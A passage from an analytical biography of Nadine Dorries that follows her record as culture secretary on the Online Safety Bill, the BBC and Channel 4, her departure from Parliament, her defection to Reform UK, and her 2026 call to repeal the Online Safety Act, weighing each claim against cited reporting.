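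She was right that the bill did not order platforms to delete legal posts by adults. But a company facing a fine of a tenth of its turnover might well decide it was safer to delete them. The duties to protect speech were also weaker than the duties on safety, since platforms only had to "have regard" to free expression. Ruth Smeeth of Index on Censorship said these protections were "not worth the paper they are written on" (Forrest, 2022, *Social media bosses must hand over algorithm data*). Parliamentary approval was also a weaker check than it sounds, because MPs can normally only accept or reject regulations, and they almost never reject them.

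Dorries's West Coast argument also overstated how much the bill would change. Politicians would choose the subjects, but the executives would still write the rules on legal speech between adults. The bill would make them explain those rules and stick to them, which would be a real improvement for users.

Other campaigners thought the bill too weak. Forrest also quoted the groups Reset and Demos, which wanted it to do more about platforms' design and how they amplify harmful posts to earn money.

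Until the bill became law, ministers could do little more than ask companies to remove content. In April 2022 Dorries asked Meta, Facebook's owner, to remove a video in which a pro-Russian British vlogger interviewed Aiden Aslin, a Briton whom Russian forces had captured while he was fighting for Ukraine. Aslin was in handcuffs, and the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war from public curiosity. The request was easy to defend, but free-speech groups feared that such requests from ministers would become routine.

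### Microsoft and the algorithms

In March 2022 the news site Politico reported that Dorries had opened a meeting with Microsoft by asking when the company would "get rid of algorithms". Its source was an official who had been told about the meeting. The London Economic noted that a lobbyist told Politico she had raised the same issue at another meeting. An official close to her said the request to Microsoft might have been "lost in translation", according to Forrest.

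An algorithm is a set of steps for carrying out a task, such as putting names in alphabetical order. All software consists of algorithms, so Microsoft could not get rid of them without getting rid of its products. A recommendation algorithm predicts which posts will hold a user's attention and puts those at the top. A company can change which posts this algorithm ranks highly, or replace it with a simpler one that shows posts in order of time.

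Windows Central's *The British government reportedly asked when Microsoft would 'get rid' of algorithms* suggests that Dorries meant the systems that feed harmful posts to people on sites like Facebook and TikTok. That is probably right, since it fits what she had told the joint committee four months earlier, although Microsoft, whose main social network is LinkedIn, was a strange company to ask.

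The story therefore doesn't prove that she had no idea what an algorithm was, but her loose public language made it believable. "It's the algorithms that cause the harm", she told ITV that same week. This imprecision matters in law because her own bill relied on algorithms, for instance to detect illegal images and estimate users' ages. The bill's wording was more careful than hers, requiring companies to assess what their algorithms did and reduce the risks, but not to abolish them.

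### The BBC licence fee

Dorries was also responsible for broadcasting, and she had long criticised the BBC. Most of its money comes from the licence fee, which households must pay to watch live television or the BBC's streaming service. On 17 January 2022 she told the Commons that the fee would stay at £159 for two years and then rise with inflation until the end of 2027.

Dorries said the government could not justify asking families to pay more for the licence fee while energy and food prices were climbing. She noted that everyone paid the same fee whatever their income, and that people who did not pay could end up in court. Labour's Lucy Powell accused her of trying to distract attention from the parties held in Downing Street during lockdown, which were then threatening Johnson's position. The BBC said the settlement would leave it £285 million a year short by 2027–28.

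The timing was convenient for Johnson, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The better objection is that the freeze saved each household only a few pounds in its first year, while the BBC lost that amount from more than 20 million households. Inflation then passed 11% in October 2022, making the cut much deeper than planned.

The day before her statement, Dorries had tweeted that this licence fee announcement "will be the last". In the Commons she said only that it was time to discuss how to fund the BBC in future. The tweet was wrong, as the fee went up to £169.50 in April 2024.

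### The plan to sell Channel 4

Channel 4 is state-owned but gets most of its income from advertising. It was set up to commission programmes from independent producers and could not legally make its own. Dowden had consulted on selling it in 2021, and in April 2022 Dorries announced that the government would go ahead with the sale.

Dorries argued that public ownership made it harder for Channel 4 to compete with Netflix and Amazon. The channel depended heavily on advertising, and it could not easily raise money to invest or build a library of programmes to sell abroad. A private owner could provide the capital, and the government would spend some of the proceeds of the sale on training and independent production.

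Opponents, including several senior Conservatives, replied that Channel 4 was not failing. It had just reported record revenue and a surplus of about £100 million for 2021. Independent producers feared that a buyer would make more programmes in-house and commission fewer from them, and others expected a profit-seeking owner to cut back on news and riskier shows. Dorries was right that audiences and advertisers were moving online, but Parliament could lift the legal restriction on the channel making its own programmes without selling it.

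In November 2021 Dorries told the Commons culture committee that Channel 4 was "in receipt of public money". The Conservative MP Damian Green had to tell her that it was not. The mistake was serious because she was deciding the channel's future and had given public funding as a reason to review it.

In May 2022 she told the same committee that some of the people in *Tower Block of Commons*, a 2010 Channel 4 series in which she had stayed on a council estate, were paid actors. Channel 4 investigated and found no evidence of this, and the production company denied it. In October 2022 the committee concluded that her claim was groundless. It was concerned that she had used parliamentary privilege, which protects MPs from being sued for what they say in Parliament, to damage the channel's reputation. It said that if she had still been in office, it might have sought to refer her to the Privileges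 Committee, which investigates MPs accused of misleading Parliament.

In January 2023 her successor, Michelle Donelan, dropped the plan to sell Channel 4. The government decided instead to let the channel make some of its own programmes, and Parliament allowed this in the Media Act 2024.

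## Leaving government and Parliament, and turning against the Online Safety Act, 2022 to 2026

Dorries stayed loyal to Johnson and did not join the dozens of ministers who resigned in July 2022 in protest at his conduct. After he announced on 7 July that he would step down, she considered standing to succeed him, but backed Liz Truss, the foreign secretary, against Rishi Sunak, the former chancellor, whom she called a "backstabber".

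Truss won and asked Dorries to stay at DCMS, repeating the offer several times, according to Fraser in *The Nadine Dorries interview*. Dorries resigned on 5 September 2022, with effect from the next day, because she wanted to concentrate on writing books. This is believable, since she had already published 16 and announced a series of six more.

### The bill after Dorries

The Online Safety Bill was still going through the Commons when Dorries left government. Her successor, Michelle Donelan, soon said she would change the "legal but harmful" duties, which covered content seen by adults, because of their effect on free speech. She said she would not change the duties to protect children.

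Dorries was furious, and in her interview with Fraser that November she said Donelan had "been in the job five minutes" and didn't understand the bill. She argued there was no reason to alter it, because the contentious stages were over and Conservative MPs had voted for it. The first claim was premature, because the government had already delayed the final Commons stages twice, as PoliticsHome's *Nadine Dorries Says New Culture Secretary “Doesn’t Understand” Online Safety Bill* noted.

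She also said she would have had to explain any weakening of the bill to the parents of Molly Russell, who took her own life in 2017, aged 14, after seeing harmful material online. But Donelan was changing only the rules for adults. Dorries's stronger argument was that young people would lose much of the bill's protection at 18.

The government dropped the duties later that month. The largest platforms would still have to offer adults filtering tools and apply their own terms consistently. Big Brother Watch's *Save Free Speech Online!* claimed the change as a victory for its campaign, but the group still called the bill a "censor's charter".

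Other amendments made the bill stricter. Parliament made it a crime to encourage serious self-harm, which addressed part of Dorries's concern. Conservative rebels won tougher criminal liability for managers over child safety, and peers strengthened the rules on checking users' ages. Dorries had predicted "one mother of a massive fight" in the Lords, but peers did not restore the adult duties. The bill became law on 26 October 2023, two months after she left Parliament.

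### The missing peerage

On 9 February 2023 Dorries announced that she would not stand at the next general election, blaming the "infighting and stupidity" that had brought Johnson down. She also hoped to go to the House of Lords. A departing prime minister can nominate people for life peerages, and Johnson had put her on his list with two other sitting MPs, Nigel Adams and Alok Sharma.

The House of Lords Appointments Commission, which vets nominees, required MPs to commit to leaving the Commons within six months. Her February announcement did not meet this condition because the election could be almost two years away. The commission rejected all three.

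On the morning of 9 June she denied that she was about to resign. Later that day she announced that she was standing down "with immediate effect", and the government published Johnson's list without her name on it.

Three days later she wrote in the Daily Mail that "sinister forces" had blocked her peerage. She later blamed Sunak, by then prime minister, and his adviser James Forsyth, two "posh boys" who she said had acted "duplicitously and cruelly". The commission's rule is a simpler explanation. It also kept out Adams and Sharma, which would be odd if the aim had been to punish Dorries.

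She had some reason to feel misled. According to The Times, Johnson and his nominees wrongly believed that the commission would vet the nominees again every six months if they promised to stand down at the election. The Sunday Times reported that after meeting Sunak on 2 June, Johnson messaged Dorries to tell her she was on the list. On the evening of 8 June, she found out that she was not. The next day she asked a senior minister whether she could be put back on the list if she resigned at once, and the minister refused.

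Sunak said Johnson had asked him to overrule the commission or promise the peerages for later, and that he would do neither. Sunak could perhaps have made sure Dorries knew the rule in time. But the false assurance seems to have come from Johnson, and she directed her anger at Sunak.

### Eighty-one days to resign

Under a rule dating from 1624, MPs cannot simply give up their seats, so announcing a resignation has no legal effect. To resign, an MP must ask the chancellor of the exchequer to appoint them to a nominal office under the Crown that disqualifies them from sitting in the Commons. Dorries announced her resignation but did not ask for this appointment.

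On 14 June she tweeted that she "absolutely" intended to resign but was waiting for information about why she had not received a peerage. She had made a subject access request, which lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them, and wanted all the unredacted messages, emails and minutes. The Financial Times reported that she was delaying to cause trouble for Sunak. She could have pursued the request after leaving the Commons, since the right does not depend on being an MP.

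While she waited, the Commons Privileges Committee named her and nine other parliamentarians in a special report of 28 June 2023 over what it called a "co-ordinated campaign of interference" in its work. The committee had been investigating what Johnson told Parliament about the Downing Street parties.

On 26 July Flitwick Town Council, which represents more than 13,800 voters, asked Dorries to give up her seat immediately. It complained about her poor voting record and said she had not held a surgery (a session where constituents can meet their MP) in the town since 7 March 2020. On 17 August Shefford Town Council also told her to go. She had last spoken in the Commons in July 2022.

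Several Conservative MPs criticised Dorries, and Sunak said people deserved an MP who represented them. The Labour MP Chris Bryant proposed using a nineteenth-century rule to order her to attend Parliament or face suspension, which could have led to a petition to remove her. On 24 August she replied that she and her caseworkers were "working daily with constituents", and dismissed the calls as the work of political opponents, although Conservatives had criticised her too.

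On 26 August the Daily Mail published her resignation letter to Sunak, in which she accused him of abandoning "the fundamental principles of Conservatism" and of whipping up a public frenzy against her. On 29 August the chancellor appointed her Steward and Bailiff of the Three Hundreds of Chiltern, an office MPs take in order to resign. She ceased to be an MP that day, 81 days after announcing her resignation "with immediate effect".

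### The by-election

Labour won Mid Bedfordshire for the first time on 19 October 2023. Its candidate, Alistair Strathern, received 13,872 votes, ahead of the Conservative Festus Akinbusoye with 12,680 and the Liberal Democrat Emma Holland-Lindsay with 9,420. Dorries had won the seat by 24,664 votes in 2019, the largest Conservative majority Labour had overturned at a by-election since 1945.

Labour won with slightly fewer votes than when it lost in 2019. The Conservative vote fell by two-thirds, from 38,692, as turnout dropped from 74% to 44%. Dorries probably made the fall in the Conservative vote worse, but Labour took Tamworth, another safe Conservative seat, on the same day with a similar swing, so the Conservatives' national unpopularity must explain most of the result. City A.M.'s *Nadine Dorries claims big tech firms are ‘too powerful’* reported that Sunak joked in the Commons that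 Strathern "might actually support me a little bit more than the last one".

### *The Plot*

Dorries had told Fraser in 2022 that she would write a political book only if it was going to "fly off the shelves". In *The Plot*, her account of Johnson's fall, published on 9 November 2023, she claimed that a secretive group of ministers, officials and advisers had conspired to bring him down, after installing and removing earlier Conservative leaders. She gave some of them names such as "Dr No". Reviewers objected that she had mistaken ordinary political rivalry for a single plan. Gaby Hinsliff wrote in The Guardian that she was "superimposing orderly design on chaos", and Christopher Howse in The Telegraph thought Johnson's own errors were enough to explain his fall. The reviewers are more convincing, because prime ministers always have rivals who want them gone, and a scandal gives those rivals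 a chance without any need for a plot.

### Google and the "big dials"

In October 2023 she used her Daily Mail column to argue that technology companies were too powerful. She complained that the government had removed the "legal but harmful" provision, which she said protected "young and vulnerable adults", and was now weakening a bill to regulate the companies' commercial power. Mitchell (2023), in *Nadine Dorries reveals Oliver Dowden told her to kick Online Safety Bill*, also quoted her complaint that the companies were "lifting the work of journalists".

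The column is better known for a claim about search engines. Dorries had asked why left-wing publications came top when she searched Google for political news. An unnamed person told her to imagine Silicon Valley had "big dials" it could turn up or down to decide what people saw. She concluded that algorithms "nudge opinion ever leftwards".

HuffPost UK's *Nadine Dorries Makes Confusing Claims About Tech Bosses With Their 'Big Dials'* described her evidence, a meeting with Google's UK executives. Beforehand, she and her team had searched for her name and found mostly negative stories from left-leaning publications. At the meeting, an executive showed her different results on his phone, and her own phone showed the same ones. When her team searched again the next day, the negative stories were back. She wrote that "someone obviously had their hand on the Google dial".

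Google's software finds the pages that match a query and ranks them using many signals, such as how closely the words match, which other sites link to the page, how recent it is and where the user is. Engineers decide how much each signal counts and regularly change the balance, so in principle they could push a particular newspaper down the list.

But Dorries did not show that anyone had done this for political reasons, let alone for a meeting with her. Results for a politician in the news can change within hours, and two phones can show different results at the same time because of their location or settings. Her team may also have used different devices from the phone she checked at the meeting. To rule out these explanations, she would have needed several people to repeat the search on devices with no search history, at fixed times before, during and after the meeting.

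Left-leaning publications could also come top without any favouritism. The Guardian is free to read, while The Times and The Telegraph charge for most of their articles, so they probably get fewer readers and links. Left-leaning newspapers are likely to publish many of the negative stories about a Conservative minister, so a search for her name would return their articles.

### Joining Reform UK

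On 4 September 2025 Dorries announced in the Daily Mail that she had joined Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing populist party. She called the Conservative Party "dead" and said the decision had taken her "12 agonising months", according to STV News' *Former Tory minister Nadine Dorries defects to Reform UK* (2025). She spoke at Reform's conference in Birmingham the next day.

She was joining a party that wanted to repeal her best-known legislation, the Online Safety Act. Farage and Zia Yusuf, one of the party's leading figures, had promised to do so in July 2025. They said they would protect children in other ways but admitted they didn't know how, according to The Guardian's *Reform UK vows to repeal ‘borderline dystopian’ Online Safety Act* (2025). Barber's *Nigel Farage slammed for saying he would repeal online safety act* quotes Peter Kyle, the Labour minister then responsible for the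 Act, as replying that anyone who wanted to overturn it was "on the side of predators".

Dorries's position on the Act was unclear when she joined Reform. Asked about the contradiction, the Reform councillor Laila Cunningham said she was "not sure how Nadine feels about it now" and suggested Dorries might have recognised that the Act was a mistake (GB News' *‘She's perhaps recognised they were wrong’*).

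### The call for repeal

Dorries settled the question eight months later. On 17 May 2026 TikTok removed a video in which Yusuf, now Reform's home affairs spokesman, promised to put migrant detention centres in areas that voted Green. It then removed a second video about deportations and warned him that further violations could lead to a permanent ban. Farage called this "unacceptable political interference from a big tech company", according to Foundation for Freedom Online's *TikTok Censors UK Opposition Party Due to Online Safety Act*.

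Within days Dorries went on GB News to call for the repeal of the Act "in its entirety". Byrne, in *Architect of the UK Online Safety Act Calls For Its Complete Repeal*, summarised her main reason as the censorship of adults' legitimate political speech. She also suggested a new bill focused on protecting children. Byrne offered one that he had helped write for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, but there is no sign that Dorries endorsed it.

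The TikTok case is weaker evidence against the Act than she suggested. Index on Censorship's *Reform’s TikTok videos and the Online Safety Act* (2026), which blames the Act for the removals, called the second video unpleasant "but not illegal". If that is right, the Act did not require TikTok to remove it. TikTok first cited the Act, then its own hate speech rules, which it could still enforce if the Act were repealed. It later restored one of the videos.

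Still, the Act encourages platforms to be cautious. They must treat a post as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that it is, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

#### Her reasons in her own words

Dorries set out her reasons more fully that September in a foreword to Big Brother Watch's *Britain's Free Speech Problem* (2026). She still called the Act's purpose "legitimate, important and honourable". But she said the Act had failed to protect either children or free speech, and that companies facing penalties found it safest to "censor first and ask questions later". She wrote that Spotify and Reddit were never supposed to put song lyrics and cigar forums behind age checks.

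She said MPs from several parties had distorted a "meticulously drafted" bill by adding "pet projects". This is only partly right. Parliament did strengthen the requirement for age checks after she left, and that probably explains some of the restrictions she dislikes. But the bill she introduced already covered small forums, required platforms to keep harmful content away from children and allowed heavy fines. The most important later change to the rules on adults' speech removed the "legal but harmful" duties, so her version would have involved the state more deeply in lawful speech than the Act does. She had fought that change and was still complaining about it a year later.

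Critics warned in 2022 that companies would delete too much, an argument Dorries now makes herself. She answered at the time that many of her critics had not read the bill. In the foreword she acknowledged the warnings but asked what was left "if we cannot have faith in the democratic process", which does not explain why she had rejected them.

She also cited schools in the London borough of Barnet, which had banned smartphones without needing the Act. Pupils there were "said to be happier", better behaved and doing better academically. Even if that is true, a school ban doesn't control what children see on their phones at home.

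In the foreword, she supported an independent review of the laws on speech, followed by "targeted" amendments. She did not repeat her call in May for repeal, which would be a much bigger change. She has not reconciled the two positions or described in detail what a replacement should contain. A law that protected only children would not solve her main problem, because websites still need to check adults' ages to know who is a child. The song lyrics and cigar forums are behind age checks because of the rules for children.

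### What the Act has done so far

The Act's defenders deny that it censors adults. In a Commons debate on a petition for repeal, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), the minister replied that the Act "does not limit freedom of speech" and that it protects free speech, because platforms have a legal duty to protect it. One MP said the Act was about responsibility and asked whether the online world should have the same safety features as the offline one. Gilbert (2025), writing for the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, argued that the objections had substance but that their supporters overstated them.

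It is too early for a final verdict on the Act. Its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on age checks that July, but it will not be fully in force until about mid-2027, according to Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026).

Age checks have had the clearest effect. An MP told the petition debate that visits to Pornhub had fallen by 77% by December 2025. Some users will have moved to sites without checks or hidden their location with a virtual private network, so the figure does not show how many people stopped watching pornography. The same MP said Ofcom had opened 76 investigations into pornography providers but had issued only one fine, of £50,000, for failing to introduce checks.

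Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Online Safety Act's child-safety duties began. Baroness Keeley, who as an MP had challenged Dorries over the Essex inquiry, cited the finding on 3 November 2026 while chairing a hearing of the Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026). The finding supports Dorries's claim that the Act has failed to protect children, but it could equally support the case for stronger enforcement.

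There is also evidence that the Act harms speech, as she says. About 300 small forums have closed or lost their independence, according to the debate published by Westminster Brief. Big Brother Watch examined eight large Reddit communities and found age checks on posts about 1970s punk bands, a paper cut and how to support a friend through chemotherapy. The group campaigns against the Act and chose striking examples, but it is hard to see how hiding such posts protects anyone. The group also counted 62,199 arrests for communications offences over five years, many of them under older laws that would remain in force if the Act were repealed.

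In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) wrote that by November 2026 "no-one is happy". Supporters of the Act thought Ofcom too slow and timid, while critics thought the law vague and too restrictive. Ofcom replied that it had to consult, gather evidence and hear companies' objections before acting. A survey publicised in Big Brother Watch's *New polling highlights UK's "censorship crisis"* (2026) found that most MPs wanted to repeal or reform the Act, but that majority combines MPs who want to abolish it with MPs who may want to make it tougher.

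Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records that the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced further steps to protect children online on 8 September 2026, the day after Big Brother Watch published its report. A ban on social media for under-16s is due to take effect in spring 2027, according to Techdirt's *online safety act*, and platforms will have to check the ages of many more adults to enforce it.
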